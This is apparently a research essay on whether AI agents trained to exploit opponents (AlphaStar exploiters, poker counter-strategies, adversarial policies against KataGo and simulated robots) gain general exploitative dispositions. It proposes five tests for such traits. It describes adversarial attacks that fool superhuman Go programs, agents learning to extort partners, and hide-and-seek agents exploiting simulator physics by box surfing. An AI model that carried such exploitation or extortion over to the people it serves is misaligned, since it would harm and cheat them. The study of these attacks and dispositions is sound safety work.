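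In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. Children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlation between different tests averaged about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The children were more consistent when they faced the same temptation again. In a later study, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. He was offered help by 63 per cent of the students with time to spare and 10 per cent of those in a hurry.

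Doris thinks people have traits but that most of them are local, so a person might be honest in exams or brave in storms at sea without being honest or brave in general.

His critics make several objections. The psychologist Seymour Epstein had already shown that traits predict average behaviour much better than they predict a single act. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.23, then the average of ten tests correlates with the average of ten others at

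(10 × 0.23) / (1 + 9 × 0.23) ≈ 0.75.

A trait that barely shows on one occasion can therefore be obvious over many. Gopal Sreenivasan argues that the experimenters and the children may have had different ideas of what counts as dishonest, so some of the inconsistency may have been only apparent. Rachana Kamtekar objects that the experiments test for isolated habits, whereas traditional virtue ethics was about how a person reasons with all of their values together.

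The objection about averages is correct, but it doesn't show that people have the traits Doris disputes. Someone whose average honesty is high may still steal whenever a certain temptation arises, and the average won't reveal it. The evidence best fits a mixture of weak general tendencies and stronger ones tied to particular situations.

We can't assume that AI agents have the same mixture as people, but the question is easier to study in them. Darley and Batson could put each trainee in one situation once, while researchers can put the same frozen network through thousands of situations, with no memory of the earlier ones, and measure both its average behaviour and how much it varies across settings. We should assume by default that a StarCraft exploiter's trait is very local, since it trained in only one game. A general trait is more plausible in a language model, which has seen text about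 almost everything people do.

### Does an exploiter want anything?

If an agent took advantage of others in many settings, whether it also had a motive for doing so would depend partly on what a motive is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Interpretationists think, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) put it, that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In Dennett's version, a system really has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures can qualify.

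*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this test to a simulated character run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software uses the character's goals to select what the character pays attention to. Interpretationists would say that the character wants to hold the party if assuming so makes good sense of its behavior across many situations.

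By this standard, a StarCraft exploiter plausibly wants to win. If we assume it does, we can predict that it will build the units its attack needs and protect them, even in positions it hasn't met before. Assuming that it wants to take advantage of the main agent leads to the same predictions and explains nothing more. An interpretationist has no reason to attribute that motive until the exploiter faces a choice in which winning and taking advantage require different actions.

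Language models are harder to interpret because their behaviour changes so much with the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires. One response they discuss is that every conversation creates a separate agent. If you ask a model to play chess, that agent's goal is to beat you, and it has no interest in the poem written in another conversation the day before. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, to conversations. The other response is that a stable goal, perhaps pleasing the user, underlies the variation.

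On the separate-agents view, an agent's goal of beating you would normally end with the conversation. But training changes every later conversation, so it could make new agents more likely to start with that goal. On the stable-goal view, an AI might play ruthless chess for the same reason it gives helpful answers, which is to please the user. We should then expect the ruthlessness to stop when the user wants something else.

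Other theories look at how the system learns. Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it contributes to a signal that drives learning. Pleasure and action usually accompany desire but don't constitute it. This account seems well suited to reinforcement learning, but it is hard to apply to an exploiter. DeepMind's training software supplied the reward of +1 for a win, and it isn't clear that the software is part of the agent. If it is, the exploiter wants to win, just as the main agents do. A saved copy plays as before but no longer learns from reward, so on a strict reading it may want nothing. The Ubisoft exploiters are better candidates for having a motive to harm, since their reward rose as the opponent's prospects fell.

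Patrick Butlin's theory is about agency more than desire. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce correct answers, as AlphaStar's networks did when they imitated human games. Reinforcement learning also takes into account how an action affects what the system will face later. An exploiter that builds aircraft early in order to win ten minutes later has learned from such effects. On this account, a network that imitates a human attack becomes an agent only when it begins to learn from winning and losing.

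Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds a higher grade of agency, in which a system can act for reasons because it uses a model of its environment to search ahead through possible futures. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero searches this way, but AlphaStar's networks choose each action directly, so its exploiters would be agents only in the minimal sense. Neither grade makes an agent exploitative, since a main agent that learned to cooperate would meet the same conditions.

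Sceptics deny that these systems have motives or intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them. If that is right, a model that writes "I'll take advantage of this buyer" hasn't stated an intention. But the buyer could still lose money, and the model could still do the same to the next buyer, so doubts about its motives don't rule out a tendency to exploit.

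Representationalists think that a desire must be an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein are hopeful about finding such states inside the network, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. But Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that the current tools are too fragile to establish beliefs or desires without evidence from behaviour.

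The accounts differ less for an experimenter than they seem to. All but the sceptical ones allow for a state that favours an outcome and guides varied behaviour towards it. An agent shows evidence of such a state when it keeps reaching the same outcome by different means as circumstances change, which also distinguishes a motive from a habit.

Animal psychologists test for that difference by changing the value of the reward. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with a drug that caused nausea. In a later test where pressing produced no pellets, moderately trained rats pressed much less, which suggests they had been pressing to get the pellets. Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing because it had become a habit. A heavily trained network could form similar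 habits, so an agent that keeps exploiting when doing so no longer benefits it doesn't necessarily have a sinister motive and may have no flexible goal at all.

### Taking up a goal and putting it down

People who deceive one another in a board game are usually honest again after it ends. C. Thi Nguyen explains how in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes players who compete because they value winning from "striving players", who temporarily take on the aim of winning because they enjoy the struggle.

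One of Nguyen's arguments that striving players exist comes from what he calls stupid games, such as Twister. The best part of Twister is falling over, but it's only funny if the players are trying not to. So the players must be able to adopt an aim they don't hold outside the game. He calls such aims disposable. Players become absorbed in them while a wider self stays in the background, ready to stop playing if a friend is upset or the house catches fire.

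If this is right, ruthless play is poor evidence of a ruthless character. The aim of crushing the opponent is real and guides behaviour, but only while the game lasts.

Nguyen also describes how such goals can persist. In what he calls value capture, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often as a number, and starts pursuing that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a writer joins Twitter to talk to people and ends up chasing likes. Ordinary games are safer because rules and time limits separate their points from the rest of life, while scores attached to work or friendship have no such boundary.

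The comparison between human players and AI agents has limits. A StarCraft exploiter has no other aims and does nothing outside StarCraft, so it can neither drop its goal nor carry it into other activities. A language model does much more than play games, so it could do either. But a person stops trying to win because they have other values and know that the game is over. Training changes weights that a model also uses for everything else, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat what it learned as part of a game. Nguyen's account suggests the hypothesis that exploitation is more likely to persist after training on tasks that look like ordinary work, such as selling goods to customers, than after training on clearly marked games. This hypothesis relies on an analogy from human psychology and would need its own evidence.

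### Five tests

These distinctions lead to five changes that an experimenter can make after training. In each case, the experimenter should keep the agent's weights frozen and run the same situations with a comparison agent that has similar ability but never trained as an exploiter. Without the comparison, researchers can't tell what the exploiter training added.

| Change | If the exploitation continues, it supports | Alternative to rule out |
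|---|---|---|
| Change the opponent | A way of exploiting that isn't specific to one victim | The opponents share a flaw, or the agent is simply stronger |
| Change the game | A general skill or tendency | The new game rewards the same moves |
| Make exploitation unprofitable | A motive to take advantage | Habit, or a wish to finish ahead |
| Offer a victim who isn't an opponent | A disposition that extends beyond rivals | The agent treats the victim as a rival |
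| Remove the competitive frame | A disposition that doesn't depend on being in a contest | The agent recognizes the old game in disguise |

The easiest test to run is to change the opponent and check whether the agent changes its play to match. Each opponent should have a different weakness, because an agent that always attacks early will beat ten new opponents if they all defend badly against early attacks.

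Researchers often can't test a game-playing network on a different game. AlphaStar's networks take in StarCraft units and put out StarCraft commands, so they can't play poker, and this inability is no evidence about their dispositions. Researchers can alter the maps or the rules, or retrain the agent and measure how quickly it learns, but retraining brings back the problem of finks. A language model can attempt almost any game someone describes to it.

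Making exploitation unprofitable takes some care, because in the zero-sum games of training, scoring as much as possible and finishing as far ahead as possible amount to the same thing. Suppose an agent moves to a game that isn't zero-sum and has these options:

| Option | Agent's score | Other player's score | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the other player | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Use the other player's mistake | +1 | −5 | 6 |
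| Block the other player, mistake or no mistake | 0 | −7 | 7 |

An agent that cares about its own score will ignore the other player, and one that cares about its lead will block. Exploiting the other player's mistake is the best choice only for an agent that favours taking advantage for its own sake. To rule out habit, researchers can then change which move exploits the mistake. An agent with that motive should switch to the new move rather than repeat the old one out of habit.

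The last two changes are easy to confuse. A victim who isn't an opponent could be a teammate, a client or a bystander who has misread a price, and can be present even during a contest. Removing the competitive frame keeps the payoffs and the people the same but describes the situation without mentioning opponents, points or winning. For example, researchers could present the table above as three ways to reply to a supplier who has sent the wrong invoice. An agent that takes advantage in the game but pays the supplier correctly has at most a local trait in Doris's sense. If it also cheats the supplier, researchers still need to check that it hasn't recognized the invoice as another round of the game.

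## Do learned exploits work against other opponents?

The simplest of the five tests keeps the agent fixed and changes its opponent. Johanson and colleagues ran an early version in 2007 with programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built a counter-strategy to each of seven programs, then played each counter-strategy against the other six programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium.

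To build a counter-strategy, the researchers had the target program play about five million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random. They counted how often the target folded, called or raised in each type of situation, used those frequencies as a model of the target, and computed a best response to the model. The full game has almost 10^18 states, so they grouped similar hands to make the calculation possible.

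Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. Every best response beat its own target. The best responses lost 35 of their 42 pairings with the other targets, and all seven also lost to the near-equilibrium program. The best response to A60, the most exploitable target, won 2,170 from it, and the near-equilibrium program won 93, but the other six best responses lost to A60 by between 48 and 557.

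The seven wins against other targets all came from best responses to three closely related programs, and four were against another program in that family. Two members of the family, S1239 and S1399, differ only in how long the same algorithm had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, 30 per cent less than the best response to S1239 won. So a small change in the victim made the exploit noticeably less profitable.

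### Trading gain for safety

A player who doubts the model can hedge. Suppose the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything, including whatever hurts the player most. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game. It is the strategy σ that maximizes

p · u(σ, model) + (1 − p) · min u(σ, τ),

where u is the player's average winnings and the minimum runs over every possible opponent τ. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response.

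Against the rock-heavy opponent from the earlier example, who plays rock half the time, the restricted Nash response depends on p. If p is below 2/3, it is to play each throw a third of the time. If p is above 8/9, it is always to play paper. In between, it is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. That mixture earns 0.17 a game from the rock-heavy player, two thirds of the 0.25 that always playing paper earns. It loses at most 0.33 a game to any opponent, a third of the 1 that always playing paper can lose. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy can earn more against the model without being more exploitable than the restricted Nash response.

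In their poker experiment, they chose p so that each restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 100. The table compares the two types of counter-strategy. "Others" is the average over the six other targets and the near-equilibrium program.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: against others | Restricted Nash response: against target | Restricted Nash response: against others |
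|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −167 | +85 | +37 |
| PsOpti6 | +330 | −63 | +234 | +32 |
| A60 | +2,170 | −472 | +582 | +7 |
| A80 | +1,048 | −318 | +293 | +11 |
| S1239 | +106 | −11 | +111 | +52 |
| S1399 | +118 | −30 | +112 | +50 |
| S2298 | +33 | −2 | +31 | +57 |

The cautious strategies gave up most of the winnings from the two weakest targets, but all seven strategies made money on average against opponents they weren't designed for. Some of this profit came from sound play, since the near-equilibrium program averaged +64 against the seven targets without modelling any of them.

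Another experiment gives better evidence that some exploits worked against other opponents. The researchers built teams of four counter-strategies, with an algorithm that chose among them during a match based on their results, and played the teams against two programs from other developers. A team of restricted Nash responses won more against these programs than the near-equilibrium program did, while a team of best responses did poorly. Both teams used models of the same four programs, so how well the exploits transferred depended on what the designers optimized for as well as on which opponents they studied.

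### Agents that only know their training partner

The poker researchers deliberately computed a response to one opponent, but agents that learn alongside each other can become just as specialized. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) tested this with a game of laser tag in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents move around a small map, see only the area near them, and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers trained several pairs, changing only the random seed, then matched agents from different pairs.

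On the smallest map, the two players' combined score fell 34 per cent, from 30.4 with their usual partner to 20.0 with a stranger. On two larger maps, where the agents saw less of the map, it fell 63 and 72 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues call this effect joint-policy correlation. It was almost absent in a game about gathering apples and another about reaching a destination, presumably because those agents had little need to coordinate.

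The measure adds both players' points together, so it doesn't show that either agent had been exploiting the other. A pair that trained together may just have settled into routes on which they often met and both scored. But the result means that a high score against a training partner is poor evidence of ability against other opponents, even those trained in exactly the same way.

Training each agent against a mixture of policies reduced the losses on the three maps to between 5 and 15 per cent. In a small poker game, agents trained this way also won more from a set of fixed opponents than agents trained by a form of fictitious self-play, but the fictitious self-play agents were harder to exploit. The restricted Nash response involves a similar choice between gain and safety.

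### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze it and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for the result of each game.

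The new blocker never learned to stand. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, without any contact. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1 per cent, so being unusual wasn't enough to beat the runner. The new blocker's particular positions made the runner's network produce bad movements.

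The researchers then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical position. The blind runner won 99 per cent of its games against the attacker, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The attack therefore depended almost entirely on what the runner saw.

In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games by kneeling, less than the best ordinary opponents won.

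Exploits could carry over between related victims, though. After the runner practised against the attacker, the attacker's win rate dropped to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runner, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had originally. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which also worked on the original runner. Tripping is cruder than a confusing pose and probably depends less on the details of one network.

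Researchers have since used attackers of this kind as training partners. In *Keep on Going* (2025), an attacker helps make a humanoid robot's movements more robust. The attacker's objective increases when the robot fails and decreases when the robot's prospects improve, much like the reward for Ubisoft's exploiters.

### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it also searches ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, the KataGo of the time was already much stronger than the best human players.

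The attacker started as a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions, then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so its search included a model of this one opponent.

The first successful attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo rated its position as far ahead and passed, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

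Researchers trained another attacker against a patched version of KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds that ring. KataGo could usually save the ring easily, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

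| Opponent of the ring attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| KataGo, no search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits per move | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| KataGo, 10 million visits per move | 72% of 50 games |
| Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits per move | 6.1% of 132 games |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 simulations per move | 3.5% of 142 games |
| People on an online Go server | Novice rank (about 17 kyu) after more than 2,300 games |

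The last row shows that the attacker had not simply become a better Go player than KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat the attacker. However, the attacker's search still assumed its opponent was KataGo when it played people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the attackers transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. The passing attacker, for example, kept improving against the newest version while its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to around 22 per cent.

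The attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a player of novice strength should win none of these games. So part of the exploit carried over to other programs, although most of the attacker's success did not.

### People can use the exploit too

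One author, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same Go server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat Leela Zero too, and other players used the ring against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

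The exploit thus transferred to other programs better than the network that discovered it. The human and computer results aren't directly comparable, since the 14 wins came against a version of KataGo, which the attacker also beats. But a person would plausibly do better against unfamiliar programs. The expert understood why the ring works, could adjust when an opponent replied unexpectedly, and could play the rest of the board well, whereas the attacker relied on predictions of KataGo's moves and was weak at ordinary Go.

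A strategy can work against many opponents even when the agent that found it can't apply it to them. Testing only the trained network would have greatly underestimated how widespread the weakness was.

### One flaw in many programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker. But new versions of the attacker, trained further, won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's network from December 2023 at 4,096 visits, and 56 per cent against the network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

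For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train this KataGo, then won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The new attacker won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence provided some protection. But the ninth attacker from the alternating rounds won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

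This ninth attacker could also beat every earlier defended version of KataGo. Its win rates alone don't establish a general ability to exploit Go programs, because all these opponents descended from the same network and the attacker used a ring against each of them. The rings varied so little that people would find each one about equally easy to defend against.

The same problem arises with programs from different developers. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks might judge the safety of a group too locally. For their third test, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The original ring attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits without extra training. A retrained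 version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

The convolutional design is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. The researchers think self-play, which all these programs relied on, is the most likely remaining explanation. A program that mostly plays copies of itself may rarely see large rings under attack, because neither copy has learned to attack them. If so, when an attacker beats several programs, we learn more about the programs' training than about the attacker.

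Two comparisons help to show whether an agent wins because its opponents share a flaw or because it has a general ability to exploit opponents. One is to include opponents with a different history, as the researchers did by putting the ring attacker on a public server. The other is to check whether the agent changes its method when the victim changes. The Go attackers switched from the passing trick to the ring, and in one case to a trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, but each switch took a new round of training. The training procedure could therefore find different weaknesses in different victims, which the frozen networks it produced could not do. AlphaStar's frozen exploiters similarly stopped winning once the main agents had learned to defend.

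These Go results are from 2022 to 2024 and concern the programs of that period. They are strong evidence about what this kind of training produces, but they don't show how vulnerable the best Go programs are today.

### Practice opponents shape who an agent can beat

The range of opponents an agent plays well against also depends on whom it trains against. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared several ways of training agents for Exploding Kittens, a luck-heavy card game in which a player who draws an exploding kitten without a Defuse card loses. Each agent was rewarded only for winning. Most first imitated a set of teachers, then trained in a league against fixed opponents and past copies of themselves.

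Three of the training recipes are especially useful to compare. In recipe A, the agents imitated six teachers. Five were trained with different algorithms, and the sixth was a bot that follows hand-written rules. Recipe A-plus was the same, except that the league reserved at least 40 per cent of its matchmaking decisions for fixed opponents instead of past copies of the agents. In recipe B-grpo, all six teachers were snapshots from a single training run.

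| Recipe | Wins against two language models | Wins against a random player | Wins against the rule-based bot | Average place among the 20 best trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The A-plus agents did best against every outside opponent but finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other. Practising against fixed opponents seems to have prepared them for unfamiliar styles of play but made them somewhat weaker against strong agents trained in similar leagues.

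In a larger tournament of 50 agents, recipe A's final agent won 76 per cent of games against its easiest opponent and 37 per cent against its hardest. The best B-grpo agent won between 49 and 70 per cent of games against every opponent and lost only 2 of its 49 matches. Recipe A's agent won the most games overall because it beat weak opponents by wide margins, but it came eighth by number of opponents beaten.

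The comparison between A and A-plus is cleaner than the one between A and B-grpo, because only the matchmaking setting changed. A and B-grpo had different teachers and different league opponents, and either could explain the gap. Ananda Kumar also used a single random seed throughout, and the three A-plus agents in the table are snapshots from one run, so another run might give different rankings.

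If the pattern holds, it is risky to infer an agent's disposition from its win rates. Recipe A's agent might look more predatory than the B-grpo agent because it does much better against weak opponents, but the difference could come entirely from what each learned to do against particular styles of play. Both agents got the same reward for winning and no extra reward for beating an opponent badly.

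### What a failed exploit says about motives

The evidence from these games suggests that a frozen agent trained against one victim usually learns a strategy that depends on that victim's flaws. The strategy may also work against related agents, or unrelated ones that share those flaws, and broader training can make it work against more opponents. An agent that adapts during play might do better against new opponents, but a high win rate against the original victim doesn't show that it can.

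These agents may have a motive to exploit other opponents even if they fail to do so. The ring attacker would lose to amateurs even if it had a motive to take advantage of every opponent, because it knows one good trick and plays the rest of the game badly. A failure to exploit an opponent is evidence about an agent's motives only if the agent was able to exploit that opponent and had something else worth doing.

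A network that plays only Go never faces that choice. It can only place stones or pass, and its training rewarded only winning. It should try to capture the ring whether it favours winning or taking advantage. We also couldn't recognize restraint in its play, because a move that spares the opponent looks the same as a mistake.

Successful transfer wouldn't settle whether an agent has an exploitative disposition either. The researcher who carried the ring exploit from one program to another was trying to expose a weakness so that developers could fix it. He would have played the same moves if he had only wanted to humiliate the programs' owners.

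## Does competition teach a general skill at finding weaknesses?

The Go attacker that surrounds KataGo's stones relies on one weakness it learned in advance, while Greenberg, the rock-paper-scissors program, looks for each opponent's weakness during play.

Competition can produce an agent that plays a fixed strategy or one that adapts to its opponent, depending partly on the training opponents. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Half of its training opponents always throw rock, the other half always throw scissors, and the agent doesn't know which kind it is facing. The best fixed policy is always to throw rock, which averages 0.5 a throw. An agent that opens with rock, remembers the opponent's throw and then plays the right counter averages 0.95 over ten throws. If every training opponent threw rock, memory wouldn't help, because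 an agent that always played paper would win every time.

### Learning about an opponent during play

Opponent modelling means predicting what an opponent will do from what it has done so far. In explicit modelling, a separate part of the agent outputs a prediction, which the agent uses to choose a response. In implicit modelling, a single network takes in the history of play and outputs a move, without outputting a separate prediction. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that explicit models need a lot of data and adapt poorly to unfamiliar opponents.

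Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained an implicit model on small card games such as Kuhn poker, a much simpler form of poker. They first generated varied opponents, some with random policies and some taken from the intermediate stages of algorithms that search for an equilibrium. They then trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to beat each opponent and recorded its whole learning history, including its early mistakes. Finally, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move in those histories. To predict well, the transformer has to reproduce the way the moves improve, so its play gets better during a match even though its weights don't change.

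Within a limited number of games, this network earned more from new opponents than an equilibrium strategy did. Against an equilibrium opponent, which has no weakness to exploit, it did about as well as the equilibrium strategy. But the researchers sampled the new opponents at random and had also used random policies in training, so we don't know how the network would do against a very different kind of player.

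An agent may have to give up some reward to learn about its opponent. In poker, players show their cards only if nobody folds. The agent in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) plays aggressively for the first 10 of 100 games of Kuhn poker, and players show their cards in about 64 per cent of those games. The agent earns less reward at first, but its average over the whole match is 0.047 a game, compared with 0.027 for the best rival method. An agent with a single memorised counter-strategy would have no use for the extra information.

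The ability to read a partner can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding each agent only for its own score. Agents that trained against many simple partners learned to identify a new partner and adopt the best response within a game. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a second agent against it, the second agent learned to extort the first, using its readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

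But when two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents that split their training between simple partners and other learners also learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect if the researchers removed the simple partners or told the agents whom they were facing. So the same ability supported either extortion or cooperation, depending on the population.

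### ROA-Star

ROA-Star, a StarCraft II system that Huang and colleagues presented in 2023, applies opponent modelling to a much larger game. They argue that AlphaStar's main agent was fragile against uncommon counter-strategies, such as the cannon rush, because it scouted poorly. In the published games, AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what the opponent was building, so it had little information about the opponent's current strategy. ROA-Star changes both how the exploiters search for weaknesses and what information every agent has about its opponent.

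Most of its exploiters are goal-conditioned, which means that they train to carry out a specified plan. The team extracted 193 plans from about 121,000 human games. During training, the league records how often the main agent wins with each plan and how closely it manages to follow it. When the league resets an exploiter, it chooses one of three types:

| Type of exploiter | Share | Starting point | Plan |
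|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | Latest main agent | One of the 10% of plans with which the main agent wins most often |
| Explorative | 50% | Imitation network | One of the 15% of plans that the main agent follows least closely |
| Unconditioned | 20% | Imitation network | None, as in AlphaStar |

An exploitative exploiter refines a plan that already works, which can expose errors in how the main agent controls its units. An explorative exploiter tries plans that the main agent has hardly practised, which can expose gaps in the main agent's strategy.

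Unusual plans are hard to learn under AlphaStar's reward for following a plan, because an agent can score well by building the common units on the list and skipping the rare ones that make the plan work. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters therefore stop earning reward for building the right items in order after their first mistake, and an extra training term pushes them towards the item they missed. On six unusual plans, exploiters trained this way built the last item correctly 50 to 80 per cent of the time once they had completed everything before it, while exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never did.

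The league does much of the searching here because it directs each exploiter's search. Better exploiters of this kind aren't necessarily better at working out an unfamiliar opponent. ROA-Star gives all its agents an explicit opponent model for that purpose.

The model has two networks trained on human games. The first takes in only what a player can see of the opponent and compresses it into a short list of numbers. The second uses those numbers to predict what the player can't see, such as how many units of each type the opponent has, which technologies it is researching, and whether it has hidden important buildings outside its base. The first network then stays fixed, and every agent in the league receives its numbers as an extra input.

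The agents also earn a reward for scouting. If H(t) is the error of the model's predictions at time t, then every 30 seconds the agent receives

max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is smallest. If a scout's discoveries cut the error from 5 to 3, the agent gains 2. It loses nothing when the error rises, because opponents naturally become harder to predict as the game goes on.

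Huang and colleagues tested these additions by training two main agents for five days, one with the additions and one without. They matched both against opponents that each specialised in a single plan.

| Opponent's plan | Win rate without opponent modelling | Win rate with opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Flying Void Rays | 54% | 60% |
| Invisible Dark Templar from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
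| Teleporting Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors, which fire explosives | 48% | 58% |

The agent with the opponent model changed what it built to suit the opponent. Against Dark Templar, for example, it built more photon cannons, which can detect invisible units. It used the same weights against every opponent, so it must have adapted during play. The win rates are weaker evidence. Only the improvement against Stalkers is large, and six-point differences could easily be chance if the team played 100 games per pairing, as it did in its tournaments.

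The complete ROA-Star system was much more robust than the team's copy of AlphaStar after each had trained for ten days with the same computing power. ROA-Star's main agent won 84 per cent of its games on average against the players saved in both leagues, and 44 per cent against its toughest opponent. The AlphaStar copy's main agent won 70 per cent on average but only 1 per cent against its toughest opponent. These results don't show how ROA-Star would compare with DeepMind's finished agents, or how it would do against a new attacker trained to beat it.

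The closest thing to such an attacker was a group of professional players. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of the professionals ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, and won 10, 12 and 10 games respectively. It also won three of five games against the second-ranked player, herO. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they studied replays and tried new strategies. Its memory covers only the current game, so it couldn't learn about them from one game to the next. The professionals' ability to do this is a broader skill than anything ROA-Star gained from training.

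### What wrestling and hide-and-seek taught

ROA-Star's opponent model predicts StarCraft buildings and units, so it would be useless in another game. Two older experiments involving researchers at OpenAI tested whether skills learned in competition carry over to tasks outside it.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to wrestle. They then left a wrestler alone in the ring, replaced its information about the opponent with zeros, and pushed it with wind. At the weakest force tested, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a robot that had learned only to walk lasted 179. At the strongest force, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a blog post about the project, exaggerates the difference by saying that walkers "would fall over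 immediately".

The skill that transferred here was balance, which the wrestlers practised in every match because their opponents kept pushing them. Balance is a by-product of competition, unrelated to finding weaknesses. The wrestlers' skills against real opponents were narrower. OpenAI reports that they learned to counter specific partners and failed against new ones, so the researchers began training each wrestler against a more varied group.

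In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build forts, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Because the simulation let agents move a box while standing on it, seekers then learned to "surf" a box to the fort. Finally, hiders learned to lock every box before building.

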